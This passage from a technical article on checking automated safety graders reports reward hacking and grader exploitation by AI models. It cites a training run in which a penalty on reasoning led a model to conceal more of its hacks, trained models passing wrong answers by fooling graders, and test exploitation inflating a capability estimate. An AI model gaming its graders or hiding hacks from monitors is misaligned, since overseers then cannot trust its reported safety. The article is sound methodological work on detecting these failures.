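Across all 12 combinations of grader and target model, graders wrongly passed 16% to 56% of incorrect answers before training and 47% to 99% after. Average test accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. Rewarding the correct answers directly raised the larger target model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the graders probably caused its lack of progress when it was trained on their verdicts. The smaller model didn't improve detectably even with correct rewards, although its accuracy stayed at about 32% instead of collapsing.

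Graders that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were generally harder to exploit (a rank correlation of −0.69 with the final level of exploitation). Careful validation before training is therefore worthwhile, but even the best grader in the table missed almost half of the wrong answers by the end of training. The models were small and the task was mathematics, so the percentages may be very different for a safety grader.

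In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of training on factual questions, most graders' agreement with people rose during training, and the main grader reached 95% agreement on 100 answers. That grader's prompt came from SimpleQA, a test in which the grader compares each answer with a known correct one, so a persuasive wrong answer is much less likely to succeed than in Wang's experiment. Safety graders seldom have a correct answer to compare with.

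### A penalty that reduced disclosure

Google described a related failure in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's accompanying safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

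If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and hacks not admitted in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A grader that relied on those admissions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. Its count would have fallen, which would have looked like progress even though hacking had increased.

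The run was small and not part of any production model. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If a grader does read the reasoning, the human labels need to be based on what the model did, because reviewers who rely on the model's admissions will miss the same hacks as the grader.

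### Updating the grader during training

One response is to train until the model starts to exploit the grader, then stop and repair the grader. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. A copy of the smaller model served as the everyday grader in each task. In each cycle, they trained the model against this grader until the expert's scores began to fall, collected written feedback from the expert on new responses, and used that feedback to update the grader.

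Training directly on the expert's scores gave the largest improvement but required around 100,000 of them. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved with fewer expert scores.

| How the grader changed | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
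| Fine-tuning on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Developers usually revise a grader by rewriting its rubric. This helped with the stories, but hardly at all after the first rewrite, and for the experiment plans it did no better than leaving the grader alone. Fine-tuning worked much better, provided the grader learned from the expert's written comments. A version trained only on numerical scores was exploited within 200 steps after every update. The fine-tuned graders received updates at fixed intervals, so the best results didn't depend on detecting when exploitation began.

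These results are encouraging, but the experts were language models and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Human experts would be slower and less consistent. Neither task involved rare violations, which would make the average response's feedback less informative.

### Agreement as a training target

Developers can also automate rubric writing. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which trains a model to write rubrics that reproduce the preferences of an existing reward model. The rubric writer proposes many rubrics, and a grader applies each one to pairs of responses. A rubric scores well if the grader's preference probabilities are close to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then favours the high-scoring rubrics, and the rubric writer's next prompt includes feedback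 on earlier attempts.

ARGO is meant to make the reward model's preferences readable, and it seems useful for that. One rubric, learned from ordinary users' preferences, rewards concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" are present and rewards accepting the user's premise. Another, for web pages, ranks appearance above whether the page works. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons.

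These examples also show why high agreement can't validate the rubric, since a rubric that matched the reward model perfectly would have the same tolerance for inaccuracy. Sodhi and colleagues report held-out accuracy of about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels and 64% for those trained on users' original choices. They generally measure accuracy as agreement with the reward model, so the comparison may favour rubrics trained on its labels and doesn't show which rubrics match people better. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, 76% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.52.

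Held-out pairs can expose overfitting, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports in a grader tuned on ten cases. But held-out pairs labelled by the same reward model can't reveal that model's mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires human labels that weren't used to train the reward model or the rubric. Sodhi and colleagues also call for end-to-end tests, in which developers edit a rubric, train a model against it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

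### When to collect new labels

A relabelling schedule specifies how many responses to label, which ones, and how often. Since training favours violations that the grader passes, most labels should go to passed responses. In the earlier example, violations made up 0.6% of passed responses before training and 3.2% after the grader's sensitivity had collapsed. A sample of 300 passed responses would therefore contain, on average, about 1.7 violations before training and 9.7 after the collapse.

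A developer could therefore raise an alarm at five or more, which would detect the collapse about 96% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time. With 100 responses, an alarm at three would detect it only 62% of the time. Mixing in some flagged responses would keep reviewers from assuming the whole batch is safe.

The timing of the checks is harder to fix in advance. In ten of Wang's 12 combinations, it took fewer than 35 steps for the grader to reach the point of passing 30% of the wrong answers it would originally have caught, and the fastest took 13. Ye and Benton checked every 50 steps, but their learning rate was less than a quarter of Wang's, so their model changed more slowly. A reasonable schedule would start with checks at steps 10, 20 and 40 and continue every 50 steps after that, with an extra check whenever the reported violation rate drops suddenly. Ten scheduled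 checks would cover a run up to step 390 and require 3,000 labels, or about 100 hours of work at two minutes per label.

Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four, so the developer should confirm an alarm on a larger sample before changing the grader. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to get a clean measurement of the correlation between grader and expert. If the larger sample confirms the problem, the developer should return to the last version of the target model that passed, because Ye and Benton found exploitation difficult to reverse. After repairing the grader, the developer should test it on held-out recent responses and rerun it on the older labelled sets.

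### The case for a separate evaluation grader

A grader that supplied the training reward is a poor choice for measuring the result, because training has specifically raised the scores it gives. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to build educational web pages, used the same automated reward for training and evaluation. On 128 pages that people also rated, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, both on scales from 0 to 1. Some of the difference may come from how the scales define a middling page, but a reader who saw only the automated score would probably think the pages were much better than the human raters did.

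A second grader helps only if it has different weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the trick that fooled the small graders also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The evaluation grader should therefore come from a different model family where possible, have its own prompt, and pass its own test against human labels of the trained model's responses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports such a test on 150 responses from 11 trained models. Its evaluation grader had an alpha of 0.786 when compared with pairs of human raters, close to the 0.807 for a held-out human. The grader rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers relied on it to track changes over training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

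The main burden is human labeling. A held-out set of 2,000 responses takes about 67 hours to label once at two minutes each, and at least twice that with two reviewers. The computing needed depends on how often the second grader runs. Liu and colleagues used 32 processors for their reasoning graders and another 32 to train the target model, for up to 120 hours, because the graders had to score every training response. An evaluation grader that scores a few thousand responses at each check would need far less computing.

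Repeated use also weakens the separation, as it does for a held-out set. If the developer picks the best of 20 training runs by the evaluation grader's score, this tends to select a model whose violations the grader misses, so that model's outputs need fresh human labels.

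## Using the grader's verdicts in release decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it commits violations. A grader's flag rate is a biased estimate of this, even if the grader played no part in training and has passed its held-out test. For example, the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 5.85% of the target model's responses when 1% are violations. If the next version of the model halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flag rate falls only to 5.43%. The developer would need more than 22,000 responses from each version for a difference that small to exceed its margin of error.

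### Correcting the reported rate

The grader's flags consist of the violations it catches and the safe responses it flags by mistake. If π is the true violation rate and p is the reported rate,

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

In the example, caught violations contribute 0.90 × 1%, or 0.9%, and false alarms contribute 0.05 × 99%, or 4.95%. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

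π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the true rate: (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the grader's errors cancelled out. After correcting for the grader's error rates, estimated from 200 human labels, the interval contained the true score about 95% of the time.

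The correction depends on those estimated error rates, and almost entirely on specificity when violations are rare. The table shows the corrected rate when the grader reports 5.85% and the developer's estimates are slightly wrong.

| Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.2% |

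An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity hardly matters, because sensitivity applies to only 1% of the responses. Specificity applies to the other 99%, so an error of one point can double the estimate or make it negative. The approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected rate has the same pattern:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

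Here n is the number of responses graded, m₀ is the number of safe responses people have labelled, and m₁ is the number of violations they have labelled. At a true rate of 1%, the specificity term has a weight of 0.98 and the sensitivity term a weight of 0.0001. With 100,000 graded responses, 1,000 labelled safe responses and 200 labelled violations, the corrected rate is 1% plus or minus 1.6 points. The specificity term accounts for about 99% of the variance, so grading another million responses would barely narrow the interval.

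The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when this denominator is only slightly above 0. For the graders that performed near chance on adversarial attacks, the division would magnify every error at least sevenfold.

Published attempts ran into these problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula's numerator is specificity minus 1, which can't be positive, so the formula can't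 recover any of the defects.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a better-documented example. It used a model to find similar pairs among reviews of scientific papers. The model's specificity was 91/94, or 96.8%, so any reported rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected estimate, which the researchers set to zero. They also resampled the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times so that their interval reflected the error in all three. A safety team should do the same and publish the upper end of the interval, because a corrected rate of 0% alone would look like proof that the model is safe.

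### How many human labels a grader can save

The corrected estimate in the example used 1,200 human labels and had a margin of 1.6 points. Human labels on 1,200 randomly chosen responses, without the grader, would have given a margin of about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the correction beats human labels alone. At a 1% violation rate and a sensitivity of 0.90, it requires a specificity above about 99.3%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, met the general condition, but a grader on an easier benchmark did.

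Prediction-powered inference combines human and grader labels more efficiently. It takes the grader's flag rate on a large set of responses and subtracts the grader's average bias, estimated from a random sample that people have also labelled. If the grader flags 5.85% of the large set, and its flag rate in the labelled sample is 4.85 percentage points above the reviewers', the corrected estimate is 1%. A refined version gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they track the human labels poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

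Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this refined version when the labels are yes/no and the sampling is random. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, the most it can do is multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

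where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. For yes/no labels this is the Matthews correlation, which was 0.36 for the example grader at 1% prevalence. The factor is therefore about 1.15, and 1,000 human labels plus any number of grader verdicts are worth about 1,150 human labels. At 5% prevalence the factor is 1.7.

Their main result is that the factor can't exceed two if the grader's raw agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the target model's own score. In a safety evaluation, that score is the share of responses that are safe, so the upper limit on agreement means that the grader makes at least as many errors as the target model commits violations. Missed violations count toward both totals. Subtracting them shows that the grader raises at least as many false alarms as it catches violations, so its precision is at most 50%.

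For a grader that does better than chance, the limit of two follows in a few lines. The squared correlation can be written as

ρ² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (precision + share of passes that are correct − 1)

The first bracket is at most 1. If precision is at most 0.5, the second bracket is at most 0.5, so ρ² is at most 0.5 and 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

Dorner and colleagues focus mainly on the newest models, which may be better at a task than the model that judges them. They assume that judging a task and performing it are about equally difficult, and say that the limit can fail where judging is much easier. A safety team doesn't have to settle whether recognising a dangerous answer is easier than avoiding one, because it can check its own grader's precision. If a new model's violation rate is 1%, the limit of two applies unless the grader's raw agreement with people is above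 99%. As models become safer, a grader of fixed quality therefore saves fewer human labels.

In the paper's experiments with yes/no scores, the factor stayed below two on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on MT-Bench, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher for better graders. A grader whose error rate is half the target model's violation rate could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to four.

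The result also assumes that the human labels come from a uniform random sample, which is the easiest assumption to change. At 1% prevalence, reweighting the earlier enriched sample of 500 flagged and 500 passed responses would give the same variance as about 3,600 randomly chosen labels. The grader is more useful here for choosing which responses people should read than for supplying the labels. But the usual interval formula is unreliable with so few missed violations, so the developer needs an exact upper limit on the miss rate, as in the worked example below.

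### Kappa bands and the cost of a miss

A gate is a condition that a grader or target model must meet before a release goes ahead. The simplest gate for a grader is a conventional kappa band, such as Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The alternative is to choose the grader whose errors cost least:

expected cost per response = π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

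The two approaches can give completely different results. Graders A and B in the table are the earlier pair with equal kappas on a held-out set of 2,000 responses, 200 of them violations. Grader C is new. A miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Grader | Violations missed | False alarms | Kappa | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0.81 | 3,000 |
| B | 10 | 66 | 0.81 | 566 |
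| C | 4 | 200 | 0.61 | 400 |

The kappa gate passes grader A, which has the most expensive errors, and rejects grader C, which has the cheapest.

Choosing between B and C requires only a rough estimate of how bad a missed violation is. On this set, C is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 22 false alarms, which would take a reviewer about 45 minutes to check at two minutes each. Missing usable instructions for a serious weapon is obviously worse than losing that time, but missing a mildly insulting reply may not be.

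The calculation has to use the prevalence expected in practice. At 1%, there are far more safe responses for C to flag by mistake, and the break-even point rises to about 246 false alarms, or eight hours of review. C is still the better choice for severe harms, but B is now better for many ordinary violations, so using one gate for every category would be wrong for some of them.

Kappa is still useful as a basic check. A very low value on a set with many violations means that the grader's flags match the reviewers' labels little better than chance, and a calculation that weights errors by severity might not show why if it is based on only a few hundred responses. The developer also has to set the weights before seeing the results, since a small change in one of them can reverse the ranking.

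### A worked release gate

A gate that combines these ideas could have three parts. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Agreement.** On a held-out set with about 10% violations, the lower end of kappa's 95% interval is above 0.50. This is deliberately lenient, so grader C passes.
2. **Severe harms.** The grader catches all of at least 59 independently labelled severe violations. With no misses in 59, the developer can be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%. If the grader misses one, the same confidence requires 93 cases.
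3. **Human review.** The grader labels each response three times. People read every response that it flags in all three runs, every response on which the runs disagree, and a random sample of those it passes in all three.

Suppose the developer will release the model only if the upper limit on its violation rate is below 1%. The developer tests the model on 20,000 responses. The grader flags 900 every time, gives mixed verdicts on 300 and passes 18,800 every time. Reviewers read the first two groups and find 150 violations. They also read 1,500 of the passed responses. Reading all 2,700 responses takes 90 hours at two minutes each.

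If the reviewers find no violations among the 1,500, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The other passed responses could then contain enough violations to bring the total to about 188, or 0.94%, so the model passes. If the reviewers find one violation, the upper limit on the total rises to 1.05% and the model fails.

A single response decides the outcome because the sample of passed responses is small. With 3,000 passed responses and two misses, the same miss rate, the upper limit would be 0.95% and the model would pass. But the developer must choose the sample size beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding responses after each failure until the model passed.

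Because people read every flag, the final rate in this procedure doesn't depend on the grader's specificity, but it does depend on the reviewers being right. A model whose overall rate is under the limit can still produce a few severe violations, so any confirmed one should go to the people responsible for the release.

### What guidance and system cards say

Official and company guidance increasingly calls for human checks on graders, but usually leaves the choice of statistic and the pass mark to the evaluator. For example, *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to validate model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The network is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document says evaluators may also consider calculating inter-rater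 agreement or using prediction-powered inference, but its advice on graders doesn't name kappa or set a pass mark. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave, so much safety grading is outside its scope.

The AAIMES Network's companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators publish the grader's prompt and model version, the extent of human auditing, and confidence intervals. It warns that a model counting refusals may make systematic mistakes that skew the result. With this information, a reader could judge how carefully the evaluator had checked the grader, but would still need the grader's error rates to correct the reported figure.

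In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, so the draft doesn't impose a release gate.

In its wellbeing guidance, discussed earlier, Anthropic asks for results at each level of severity and for expert involvement in borderline pass/fail cases, but it doesn't specify a coefficient or threshold for agreement. The gate above suits both requests better than a single kappa would.

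In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, how they scored it and how they checked that the result was valid, but doesn't ask for agreement between graders and people. One of the playbook's examples shows why human review matters. The evaluation organisation METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some apparent successes came from exploiting the test, and removing them cut the estimate to about six hours.

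System cards show how a grader's results enter a release decision, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no kappa, no percentage agreement between a safety grader and people, and no minimum standard for a grader. The closest it comes is to state, without a figure, that GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes "were shown to be consistent with human ratings".

The card tests whether differences between models are statistically significant. The share of acceptable responses fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content, and both drops were significant. But the test treats the grader's verdicts as correct, so it can show that the grader flagged the new model more often, but not whether people would have done the same. For its jailbreak results, OpenAI acknowledges that the grader has to withstand many attempts, and calls the results "directional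 rather than definitive".

OpenAI did not treat every poor score as a reason to stop the release. On a set of difficult synthetic prompts about biological threats, the model alone gave an acceptable response 48.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI then tested the model together with its automated safety monitors, and the figure rose to 92.3%. A release decision can therefore depend on the whole system, so the developer has to validate the graders on that system's output too.

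Publishing a grader's error rates would greatly change how readers could interpret its reported violation rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the 5.33% violation rate described in the first section. If the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, that reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.4%. With a specificity of 99%, it would imply 4.9%. These error rates are hypothetical but plausible for a safety grader, and the two results would probably lead to different decisions.

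The relationship between the grader and the target model also matters. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common fault. These documents contain no evidence that a kappa gate is standard practice, though developers may well calculate kappa or set thresholds internally.

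### When a converged grader needs another test

A change to the grader, the rubric or the kinds of responses it labels calls for a new check.

| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The target model | Sensitivity and specificity on fresh labels from the new model |
| The grader's model, prompt or settings | Old and new verdicts on the development set, as described earlier |
| The rubric | Everything, after people relabel the reference responses under the new rules |
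| The languages, products or attacks covered | Agreement on fresh labels from the new material |
| Possibly nothing, but an outside provider runs the grader | Verdicts on a small fixed set, at regular intervals |

The last row is needed because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it.

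A new target model is the most frequent change and the easiest to overlook, because the grader itself stays the same. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the violation rate changes, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different violation rate from the responses under test. A developer could therefore measure sensitivity and specificity once and use them for several models, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the grader has to behave the same way on each model's responses.

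Even a small departure from that condition can reverse a comparison. Suppose the new model's true violation rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, but its style causes more false alarms, lowering the grader's specificity from 95% to 94.5%. The reported rate rises from 5.85% to 5.92%, so the safer model looks slightly worse. Measuring specificity to within half a point would take about 7,300 labelled safe responses from the new model. Estimating the new model's violation rate directly, by having people label samples of its flagged and passed responses, usually takes less work.

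### Keeping model generations comparable

Improving the grader creates a different problem, because the old published rate is not directly comparable with rates from the new grader. Suppose a developer replaces the example grader with one that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, just as the true violation rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1.00% | 0.50% |
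| Old grader reports | 5.85% | 5.43% |
| New grader reports | 1.94% | 1.47% |

The true violation rate fell by half between the two models, but comparing the old card's 5.85% with the new card's 1.47% suggests a fall of three quarters because the cards used different graders. When the new grader is used for both models, the flag rate falls by 24%, which is a fair comparison of flag rates but understates the true reduction. The developer should publish both models' results from the same grader, along with corrected rates where the grader's error rates are known well enough.

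This requires saving the old model's responses, because the developer may have retired the model by the time the grader changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the full logs of both the target model and the grader, and numbering each version of an evaluation. A small set of human-labeled responses is also worth keeping, because running every new grader on it immediately shows any shift in strictness.

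Some organisations already recalculate old results. OpenAI recomputed earlier models' scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after changing how it ran the test. METR re-evaluated models after expanding its set of tasks and moving to new software. Where nobody has done this, readers should avoid comparing scores across cards, as the GPT-6 Astra card warns.

The way a developer chooses prompts can bias a comparison between models, and rerunning the grader doesn't remove that bias. OpenAI built its current production tests around cases where its existing models were not giving ideal responses. OpenAI also notes that attackers designed the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains those models' lower scores. If a developer selects prompts because a grader flagged the old model's answers, some of those flags will be false alarms or one-off lapses, many of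 which won't recur. A new model that is no safer would then score better than the old one on the same prompts. To avoid this, the developer can compare the two models on prompts chosen without looking at either model's results.
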